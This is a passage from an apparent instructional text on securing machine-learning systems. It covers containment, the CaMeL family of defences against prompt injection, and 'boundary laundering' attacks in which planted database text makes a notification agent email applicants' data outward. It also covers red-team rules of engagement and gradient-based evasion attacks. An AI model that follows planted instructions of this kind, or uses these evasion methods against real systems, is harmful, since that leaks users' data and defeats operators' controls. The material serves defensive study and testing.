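The choice of model also affects security. A model's *capacity* is how complicated a pattern it can express, which depends on its type and number of parameters. A model with too little capacity makes mistakes on unusual inputs, which an attacker can exploit. A model with too much may memorise training records, behave unpredictably on inputs unlike any in its training data, and leave room for an attacker to hide malware among its parameters. The NCSC advises teams to try simple, interpretable models first and to justify anything more complex. This is practical for the shop, whose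 payment records fit in a table. Probably no simple model works for the image site, so it has to accept the extra risk or *prune* a large model by removing parameters it can do without. Pruning can reduce accuracy, and the NCSC notes that most experience with it comes from research.

### Queries, outputs and logs

Many attacks on a deployed model need a large number of queries. A limit of 50 queries a day for each account would stretch a 1,000-query attack over 20 days, although an attacker with 20 accounts could still finish in one day. Making accounts harder to open, for example by requiring a credit card, partly prevents this but also inconveniences honest users.

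The amount of detail in each answer also affects security. The image site can tell the uploader only whether the picture stays up, show moderators a rough level of confidence and reserve exact scores for engineers. The NCSC acknowledges that some attacks work with only the decision, but they are harder to carry out. Giving less detail also makes outsiders less likely to notice when the model misbehaves. Teams should also look for accidental disclosures. If the site's web page shrinks every picture before sending it, for instance, an attacker can read the model's input size from the page's code.

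Logs let the team investigate an attack it didn't notice at the time. The NCSC recommends recording the content, timing and frequency of queries, and deciding during development what normal use looks like. Software can then slow down an account that sends hundreds of near-copies of one picture, and a person can review the case. But the logs contain users' pictures, so the team has more private data to protect. Staff also have to spend time on false alarms.

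### Retraining and retirement

Retraining can give outsiders influence over the next version of a model, so the NCSC's rule is to treat every retrained model as a new one. The image site would hold new user reports in a separate store, filter them, train a candidate model, and run it beside the current one before release. A person would review any large change in a tracked measurement, and the team would keep the old model ready in case it had to revert. A backdoor may not change any of these measurements unless the test data contain its trigger.

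These checks delay updates, which gives attackers more time to use an attack that works. Raff and colleagues observe that even quarterly retraining limits how long an attack stays useful. A site facing a new attack may therefore want to release an update quickly, while a site facing false reports should wait. One compromise is to retrain soon on examples that staff have labelled and wait longer before using reports from users.

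A retired model can still leak information about its training data, but retirement is easy to neglect because the model no longer seems to matter. The NCSC recommends writing down a model's expected lifespan and method of disposal when the team creates it, with particular care for copies on devices outside the team's control. If the site has banned people based on a model's decisions, it may need to keep the logs, and perhaps the model, as evidence to defend those bans. Anything it archives needs the same protection as before.

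### Containment

The controls described so far reduce the chance that an attacker fools the model. *Containment* means designing the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. The NCSC tells designers to ask what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would find out, since they can't rely on the model's output to reveal it.

The image site's language model, for example, might read planted text telling it to delete user accounts. Ordinary code around the model could accept only two answers, "hold" and "pass", and ignore everything else. The planted text could then get one picture through or hold one back, but it could not delete an account. The drawback is that the model can no longer act by itself against an account that posts a hundred violent pictures.

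Containment works best against harmful actions, which the surrounding software can block, limit or reverse. It is harder when the model causes harm by failing to act, as when it lets a violent picture through. The site could show pictures from new accounts to at most 200 people until a moderator has checked them. This limits the damage from each picture, but honest new users also have to wait to reach more people. The NCSC accepts this kind of loss as normal and warns that restrictions outside the model may limit the benefits of using machine learning.

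Developers can also combine several models that differ in type or training data, so that an attacker has to fool more than one. This requires more computing power, and it helps less if all the models are built on the same public base model, since one attack may then work on all of them.

### When other design choices can replace a robust model

A robust model is one that attackers cannot easily mislead. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should try other design changes first, because robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train.

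They support the argument with a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy it would lose by becoming robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally good when:

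c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = (1 − A + z)(c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. For a model with 95 percent accuracy and one attack in a hundred inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is the better choice only if its accuracy is above 94.05 percent.

If training for robustness adds a cost D to each prediction, it is worthwhile only when an error costs more than D / (Ap − z). If the robust model in this example loses half a percentage point of accuracy (z = 0.005), an error has to cost more than 222 times D. If z is at least as large as Ap, robustness is never worthwhile, however expensive the errors are.

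Raff and colleagues recognise that this result depends heavily on assuming that an attack and an ordinary error cost the same. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may return the money or be taken to court, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 points of accuracy under the same equation, instead of 0.95.

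The calculation also needs an estimate of p. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If staff check 1,000 and find no attacks, they can be 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3 percent of inputs, provided they would recognise any attack in the sample.

The argument is more persuasive in particular cases. In one fraud, attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. A more robust face model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would instead register people in person and give each one a cryptographic key. They also discuss a printed patch that hinders facial recognition when worn on a hat. A human operator could crop out the patch, and anyone who sees it can tell that the wearer is hiding something.

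Raff and colleagues include a case where the argument fails. Cylance, an anti-virus company, used a machine-learning malware detector together with a list that reduced false alarms. Researchers worked out the list from the product and inserted text from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Because Cylance sold the product to home users, any attacker could buy a copy and practise on it in private. Query limits and account checks have no effect on someone who owns the software, and Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

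They make further exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, since attackers have more to gain there. They also expect that as an organisation closes the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left.

The case against robustness is weakest for poisoning. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic and put its probability near zero, but the values in their risk table rest partly on their own judgement. They found no real cases of poisoning by an attacker without inside knowledge, but they excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A site that retrains on user reports gives outsiders the access they need, since they can submit false reports with little effort.

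They also infer that far fewer evasion attacks are viable in practice, citing a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, against 100 percent with full knowledge. But the card thieves in the shop example broke even at one success in four, so they would make money at a 33 percent success rate. Requiring a credit card wouldn't stop them either, because they have 40 stolen ones. A team that relies on a substitute for robustness has to test that it hinders the attacker in its own threat model.

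### Separating instructions from data

Containment is especially important for *agents*, language models that can call tools such as an email program or a database, because a prompt injection can lead to real actions. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this gives no guarantee. They cite attacks that defeated a combination of two such defences with a 100 percent success rate.

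The alternative is to keep outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, where LLM stands for large language model. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a system on this pattern, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to Ana:

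1. A *privileged* model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to Ana.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The privileged model never sees what they contain.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
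4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the security policy permits the action.

If the notes contain an instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger, the program has no step that would send them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can select a branch the program already contains, but cannot add one.

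An attacker can still make the summary false. If the program takes Ana's address from the notes, the attacker can also replace the address, and then only the policy can stop the email. Someone therefore has to write a rule such as "never email private data to a person who isn't allowed to read it". The design also assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a tool's description.

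The guarantee holds only if the interpreter tracks data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter may still label "no" as trusted, even though it depends on the email.

### The cost in completed tasks

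CaMeL's main drawback is that it plans before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open an email and, if the task turns out to require another document, fetch it. CaMeL can do this only if the privileged model included that step when it wrote the program.

Estimates differ on how much defences such as CaMeL reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, while keeping task performance "comparable". Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for this family of defences at up to 30 percent on the same benchmark. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it allows the unprotected agent unlimited human approvals and the protected agent none.

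Peters-Gill and colleagues report newer figures from 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which an orchestrating agent divided among four specialist agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The researchers had to add full descriptions of each tool's output because the privileged model must write code to handle results it has not seen. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning, but even 13.4 points is a large reduction.

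### Restricting what tainted data may trigger

Letting the agent read untrusted text, but removing certain powers when it does, can avoid some of this loss. Kolluri and colleagues attach labels to all data. One label records whether the data are trusted, and anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, or *tainted*. Another lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

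Two rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action without approval only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data out if every recipient has permission to read the data, even when untrusted text influenced the decision. Anything else needs a person's approval.

FIDES, an earlier agent by several of the same researchers, applies such rules but does not tell the planning model about them. The model may therefore open an untrusted document unnecessarily and then need approval for every later consequential step. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, which includes the rules in the model's instructions and makes it justify opening a document. On AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed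 24.3 percent. With o4-mini, when people could approve actions, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 against 75.7 percent) but needed about half as many approvals.

Fewer approvals may improve security, because people who see constant requests start to accept them without reading them. But Prudentia also lets a user *endorse* a whole document, after which the agent treats its contents as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one. If the user misses a planted eleventh task, the agent can carry it out without asking again. The AgentDojo experiments do not measure this risk, because the researchers assumed that people would stop every malicious action.

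They also tested Prudentia against planted instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The conditions were favourable, however, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and could do both without reading anything an outsider had written.

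### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several agents work together. They applied CaMeL to three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

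The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs. But the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted text, in its written instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its privileged model added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data become trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can pass one tool's results into the next request, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source lacks system-wide control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

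Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every message between agents two parts. One carries instructions and must not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot see. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that they had adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and design:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
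|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that still worked with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

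Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the last row of the table that GPT-5.5 needs no such design. The benchmark's attacks were not adapted to the model, and in a large competition, adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. For the strongest models, multi-CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a better reason to use it than these success rates. That guarantee depends on CaMeL's interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends, so a value that the interpreter wrongly labels as trusted could still end up in an instruction.

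## Who does the testing, and under what rules

An attacker can attack an agent protected by CaMeL by fooling the language model or by finding data that the interpreter labels wrongly. A tester needs to understand both language models and software to try both attacks, and few people have experience with both. A company therefore has to choose its testers carefully. It also has to decide how far to separate them from the developers and agree with them on what they may attack.

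### What data scientists and security engineers know

A data scientist at the image site knows which kinds of picture are rare in the training set and how the site shrinks each upload before classifying it. Testers can use both facts to decide where to attack. Data scientists also know how much the model's accuracy varies between training runs. If accuracy falls by half a point after an attack, but retraining alone can change it by a whole point, the testers can't yet attribute the drop to the attack.

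Data scientists who test their own model may never have broken into a server, and they tend to look for the errors that people in their field already measure. They also have a reason to hope the attack fails, because a serious finding delays their release.

A security engineer knows how to exploit an outdated library to reach the model registry, and is used to working within an agreed scope and documenting each step. But an engineer who expects a system to either grant or refuse access may give up on an attack against a model after one failed attempt.

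Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, though sometimes one person held both jobs. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were secure against these attacks. One respondent whose company rented its models expected the provider to make them robust.

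Another analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". That ranking may have been sensible for the organisation. The sample favoured security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care and left out start-ups, so it probably doesn't exaggerate how unprepared companies were in 2020. Some of the gaps have since narrowed. For example, the paper called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE ATLAS now provides.

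In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues studied the start-ups that Kumar and colleagues had left out. They interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their pipelines and discuss possible threats. Of the 14 who completed a questionnaire, 12 had taken courses or seminars in machine learning and six in security. The practitioners did well on a test of machine learning but knew few of the attacks against it. In the interviews, participants sometimes mixed machine learning security with general security, for example by moving from evasion to cryptographic keys in a single sentence.

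Bieringer and colleagues describe this as confusion, and it is confusion when the task is choosing a defence. But the same practitioners thought about whole workflows, whereas most academic papers study a model in isolation. Thinking about the whole workflow is useful in a penetration test, where the attacker may well need both the evasion and the keys. The study provides little evidence about large companies, because the two multinationals the researchers approached declined to take part after internal risk assessments.

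*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a lack of exposure to attacks and related tools was a key obstacle to awareness. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found that awareness of threats was low because developers put functionality first.

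Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own small online survey, which asked 12 professionals about their background and their concern about attacks on machine learning. At the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, concern was significantly linked to security background but not to machine learning background. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed by chance if none existed. The two questions about security background gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two about machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056.

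The gap between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to support that contrast. The researchers also ran six such tests, and a standard correction for this lowers the cut-off to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. Ten of the 12 participants had worked in machine learning, so there was hardly anyone to compare them with. Some had answered a poster at a cybersecurity conference, where people are likely to worry about attacks anyway. The survey is compatible with the idea that data scientists think less about attackers, but the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues are better evidence that training in machine learning does not by itself teach people about attacks.

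### Developers, mixed teams and independent testers

Leaving all testing to outsiders would be wasteful. Developers can attack a model on the day they finish training it. They have full access, already know the system, and can fix the flaws they find before other software depends on it.

Developers tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence. Šrndić and Laskov's weak attack on their own PDF detector is one example. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or work close to it. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". Testers can therefore lose some independence just by working near the developers, even if they have a separate job title.

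A mixed team accepts this risk in return for shared knowledge. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) adapts a scheme from conventional security in which a yellow team builds the system, a red team attacks it and a blue team defends it. The paper adds three teams that connect these roles. If the red team finds that violent pictures pass an image classifier when turned upside down, the purple team, which works with attackers and defenders, adds rotated pictures to a standard set of attacks. The green team builds a defence into the next model, and the orange team teaches the developers to expect such tricks. One person can belong to several teams, so a small company doesn't need separate staff for each.

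Kalin and colleagues propose this arrangement but did not try it on a project. Attacks that the team cannot stop without missing its performance targets go to a review board as known risks, which is sensible. But the green team, which has to meet those targets, also judges the outstanding risks as it prepares the release. This is a weakness because, as Kalin and colleagues observe, performance and defence usually conflict. Somebody without a stake in the release date should judge those risks.

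Unlike developers, an independent team has no model of its own to defend. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers work out how much damage an attack would do, and that an independent team attacks the system to learn how likely the attack is to succeed. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, published a guide in 2025 to red teaming systems built on language models. It similarly requires the person who plans and carries out the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system. That manager still supplies diagrams, settings and a place to test, so that the testers don't spend much of their time learning what the developers could have told them.

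Working for a different company does not guarantee a tester's independence. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for outsourcing firms, and both described pressure to go easy. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. The other's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system. Managers first thought the fake disaster reports from the test might make good publicity, but later they angrily ordered the team to stop the attacks, even though the defenders could not fix the flaw.

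Late testing makes such pressure more likely. Eleven participants said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when fixing a basic flaw means missing the release date. Testers may also be outranked, as in one government project where six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. These accounts show how an independent test can go wrong, but they are one-sided recollections from a small group, recruited partly through each other, so they don't show how often it does. Most of the work they describe concerned harmful content rather than intrusions.

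The three arrangements are useful at different times. The image site could have its developers run known attacks after each training run, have a mixed team work on new ones during development, and bring in independent testers while there is still time to change the design. The independent testers should report to an executive who is not responsible for the release date. Setting the failure threshold in advance, as the electronics shop did, makes it harder to redefine a bad result as acceptable.

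Siva Kumar (2026), first author of the 28-organisation study, announced an alliance of outside testers for Microsoft in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft argues that a single internal team cannot cover every language, region and specialism that modern systems require. Eighteen university groups take part, and the University of Washington received an unrestricted gift of $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). Such a gift does not depend on what the researchers find, although they may hope for another.

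### One red team or two

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of conventional red teaming, which goes further than forming mixed teams within a company. They counted published papers and found that each field omits what the other attacks. They reason that real attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or in the software around it.

They also argue that merging takes less work than starting again. Conventional red teams already have rules of engagement, well-maintained tools and procedures for disclosing flaws. They have also adapted before, to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Many AI testing tools are research code that nobody maintains. Conventional teams would gain people who know how to provoke rare failures and test systems whose behaviour varies.

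Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that learned models differ in kind from other software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that applying conventional security practices would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. *AI Red Teaming*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives some support to this position. It describes conventional red teams as testing whether an attacker can get into a system, and AI red teams as testing whether an attacker can make a system act against its own constraints. AI red teams write prompts and plant documents instead of scanning a network, and their results fall on a scale rather than being a yes or no.

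Sinha and colleagues reply that the systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities even if they differ in kind themselves, and that parts which are secure individually can be insecure in combination. The second point is more convincing. On the image site, a prompt tester might report that planted text makes the language model request an account's deletion, and a colleague might reply that the model can't delete accounts. A security engineer might separately find that the deletion service accepts any request from the model's server. Each finding looks minor on its own, but together they mean that planted text could get an account deleted.

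This shows that one test has to cover both parts, but two teams that share their notes could also do that. The literature counts show a gap between the fields, not that a merger would close it, and Sinha and colleagues don't compare merged teams with separate ones. A merged team would also lack some skills. For example, Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists when a test concerns users' mental health. A penetration test probably needs at least joint planning and a joint review of findings. For testing agents, OWASP's *AI security testing* calls for expertise in both machine learning and attacking systems, so OWASP's view of how different the work is does not lead it to recommend separate tests.

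### The phases of an engagement

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an engagement into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft appeared for comment in July. The table combines these phases with the roles in Japan AISI's guide. The split between data scientists and security engineers is one workable arrangement.

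| Phase | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The company and the testers set objectives, scope and rules | The system's manager, with the lead tester |
| Reconnaissance | Testers gather information about the design and defences, for instance by inferring the model family from how it refuses requests | Security engineers |
| Attack surface mapping | Testers chart every point where an outsider can reach or influence the system | The lead tester, with data scientists |
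| Exploitation | Testers carry out the attacks | Data scientists for data and models, security engineers for the surrounding software |
| Persistence | Testers check whether an attack outlasts one session, for example in an agent's memory, and whether it can gain further powers | Security engineers |
| Impact assessment | The team measures what data leaked and how far the damage could spread | The lead tester, with risk managers and specialists in the subject |
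| Reporting | The team scores the findings so that others can reproduce them | The lead tester, with data scientists checking the figures |
| Remediation | Engineers repair the system and turn successful attacks into regular tests | The system's manager |

Japan AISI's guide covers similar topics in 15 steps and gives more detail on how the professions should communicate. The lead tester first explains what an attacker might do, such as making a language model write a command that another program runs. Data scientists and security staff judge whether the attack is feasible and which systems it would affect. The system's manager and the risk department then estimate the harm to the business. This order makes sense because a data scientist who has not heard the attacker's plan may dismiss the model's strange output as a quality problem.

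Before attacking, the team should check that each protection works under normal conditions, as the testers of the security assistant did when they began with a clean run. It should also test some protections without going through the model. On the image site, ordinary code is supposed to accept only "hold" or "pass" from the language model. A tester can send that code a request to delete an account in minutes, whereas getting the model to write the request might take days. If the code accepts the request, the site has a serious flaw, even if nobody has yet gotten the model to write it.

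OWASP recommends sending attacks that go through the model to the complete system, with the filters, permissions and settings used in production. Testing the model alone can exaggerate the danger by leaving out a filter, or miss a danger that comes from a tool. The team should agree in advance which parts to test and how thoroughly. OWASP treats anything left untested as a finding to report, so readers won't assume the training data passed just because the report doesn't mention it.

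### What the rules of engagement must settle

The rules of engagement turn this plan into permission. Sinha and colleagues describe them as an agreement with duties on both sides. The company defines the scope and protects testers who act in good faith from legal action, and the testers keep to the scope and the chosen threat model. Drawing on their advice, Japan AISI's guide and OWASP (2025), whose *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* has a checklist for such rules, the image site and its testers would need to agree on at least the following:

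- *Targets and exclusions.* The rules name the models, servers and accounts that testers may attack, the methods they may use and the areas they must leave alone. They also state what the testers know at the start.
- *Permission from others.* If the site rents its language model, the site's consent does not cover the supplier's servers. Testers have to follow the supplier's terms and query limits, and avoid attacks that could slow the service for its other customers.
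- *Environment.* Testers may use the live site, a staging copy that closely resembles it, or a development system.
- *Personal data.* The rules state which records testers may see, where they keep them and when they delete them. A contract with an outside firm should cover confidentiality and may forbid subcontracting.
- *Level of proof.* Japan AISI distinguishes between showing that an attack is possible, giving evidence that it is likely to succeed, and carrying it out. For a flaw that could delete accounts, a test account is proof enough.
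- *Queries and costs.* The rules set a limit on both, and say who pays.
- *Contacts and stop conditions.* Everyone knows whom to call, who can halt the test and how to restore the system.
- *Reporting.* The rules say who receives urgent findings at once and when the testers may publish.

Testing on the live site gives the most realistic results, but it can harm real users. An attack might slow the site or fill its logs with alarms. If the classifier learns from users' reports, the testers' false reports could affect the next version. The site's operators can mark test accounts so that the retraining software ignores their reports, and should check that this works before the test begins. Testing on a staging copy avoids most of these problems, but the copy may lack the traffic, data or settings that make an attack succeed.

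Testers of a live system also have to decide whom to tell about the test. Japan AISI advises them to warn the people concerned and, where necessary, to have monitoring staff suppress alerts from the test. This prevents a false emergency, but the test then can't show whether staff would notice a real attack. If detection is one of the objectives, the alerts have to stay on, and only a few people outside the monitoring team should know about the test. Those people need a quick way to check whether a suspicious event came from the testers, because a real attack may happen during the test period.

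Testers can hardly avoid personal data when they try attacks meant to extract it. A tester who tries membership inference on the image site might confirm that the training set holds a picture used to harass a particular user. Before training, the site can instead add pictures made for the test to the training set and ask testers to detect those. If testers still reach a real user's data, they should record how they reached it, stop, and copy no more than they need as proof.

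The rules should protect the testers too. People testing this site will see violent pictures, perhaps for weeks. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting such exposure and offering help afterwards. Participants interviewed by Ren and colleagues reported that most companies offered no formal psychological support.

Query limits affect what testers can find. Suppose they have 300 planted texts and want to run each one 20 times against three versions of the system, which makes 18,000 runs. At 2 cents a run, this costs €360. If each run starts an agent that reads long documents and calls several tools, it might cost 50 cents, for a total of €9,000. Cutting the repetitions would save money but miss more attacks, since even with 20 tries, an attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of never succeeding. It might be better to drop one version of the system, or to run every text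 a few times and repeat the promising ones. Testers may also want to check whether an attacker could run up the company's bill on purpose, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". That test needs a spending cap enforced by the supplier or by separate software.

Stop conditions work best when they leave little room for argument. The image site could require testers to stop if:

1. the site wrongly removes more than 1 percent of ordinary users' pictures in any hour;
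2. a test changes or deletes a real user's account;
3. testers find signs of another intruder;
4. spending reaches the agreed limit.

The rules should also say who may restart the test. A manager who dislikes the findings should not be able to end the test by invoking a stop condition, so the final report should include any permanent halt, the reason for it, and the name of the person who ordered it. This would have left a record of the pressure on the weather-system testers, although it would not have removed that pressure.

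### AI agents as testers

AI agents now carry out some of these attacks. Japan AISI lists them, along with manual work and automated tools, as a way to run a test. Microsoft presented Project Perception in July 2026. According to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils Project Perception and New AI Cyber Model for Enterprise Security*, it coordinates three teams of specialised agents, one of which simulates attacks on an organisation.

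It is harder to say what share of machine learning tests agents perform. Microsoft's rewards for reported software flaws give indirect evidence. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that 562 researchers earned rewards in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before, and describes a dramatic rise in AI-driven reports in the second half of that period. This shows that AI has changed the search for flaws. However, Microsoft had also made more products eligible, and the figures cover software in general, not just machine learning systems.

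Older evidence suggests that automated tools do a small share of the testing, but it is outdated because it comes from interviews that predate the agents companies now deploy. Of 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on them, and participants called the existing tools inaccurate or poorly matched to their needs. Even then, one participant used ChatGPT to rewrite one piece of misinformation in many ways, and the whole team adopted the method.

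It makes sense to automate producing variations of attacks, running each attack hundreds of times, and repeating the set after every change to the system. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) quotes Microsoft as wanting safety to become "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint". Microsoft's older tool, PyRIT, helps security researchers examine a finished system, while the newer RAMPART is meant for engineers. Such automation could reduce late testing because nobody has to wait for a red team.

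Automated testing also creates more results to judge. Software can easily check whether an answer contains a planted password, but OWASP notes that some harmful outputs have no obvious pattern, so another model or a person must evaluate them. If agents make 10,000 unsuccessful attempts and the grading model wrongly marks 2 percent as successes, people have to sort 200 false alarms from the real findings. The grader may also miss real successes, so someone should check a random sample of the attempts it marked as failures.

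An agent that attacks systems needs rules of engagement as much as a person does. It may hold passwords and act faster than anyone can supervise. It also reads text from the system under test, and a prompt injection in that text could make it attack the wrong target. OWASP warns that controls which exist only in a model's instructions are not enforced against injection, so writing the scope into the testing agent's instructions is not enough. Separate software should block addresses outside the scope, limit spending and cut off the agent's access when a stop condition is met.

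People still have to decide which systems an agent may attack, what harm counts as a failure and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An agent can supply evidence for each decision, but it cannot give the company's consent or take legal responsibility for a deleted account. The rules should name a person who can stop the agent at any hour and is responsible for what it does.

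## Testing whether altered inputs fool the model

Once everyone has agreed on the rules, the testers can start with evasion, a convenient first attack because it requires only the finished model and some inputs that the model classifies correctly. The testers alter those inputs within the limits of the threat model and count how many the model then misclassifies.

### Evasion as a search for the largest loss

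Training relies on a *loss*, a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the true label and small when it agrees. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. An evasion attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

maximise L(w, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here w is the trained parameters, x the original input, y its true label, δ the change and S the set of allowed changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to describe attacks and defences together. In tests on images, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most a fixed amount ε. If ε is 8/255, a colour value on a scale of 0 to 255 can move by up to 8 levels, which people barely notice.

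A small linear model shows how such an attack works. Suppose a classifier multiplies three features of a payment by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and flags the payment as fraud if the total is above zero. A payment with the features (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.7. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε lowers the score most by reducing the first and third features and raising the second, each by ε. This reduces the score by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. The score reaches zero when ε = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2, at the point (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), so the payment can get through if the limit is 0.2 or more.

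The attack works because all the small changes push the score in the same direction. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If a linear model gave each value a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, changing every value by 1/255 could move the score by 5.9. Deep networks are not linear, but this helps explain how changes too small to see can fool them.

The result also depends on how the testers measure the size of a change. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each feature separately. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and in this example the attacker would need a distance of 0.31. An attacker who could alter only one feature would have to lower the first by 0.35. A statement that a model "resists changes of 0.2" therefore means little unless it specifies the distance measure.

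### Projected gradient descent

In the linear model, the weights show the attacker which way to move each feature. In a neural network, the best direction varies from one input to the next, so the attack has to keep recalculating it. It does this with the *gradient* of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each input value increased slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this update:

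x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(w, x_t, y)))

The testers run it as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the allowed changes.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
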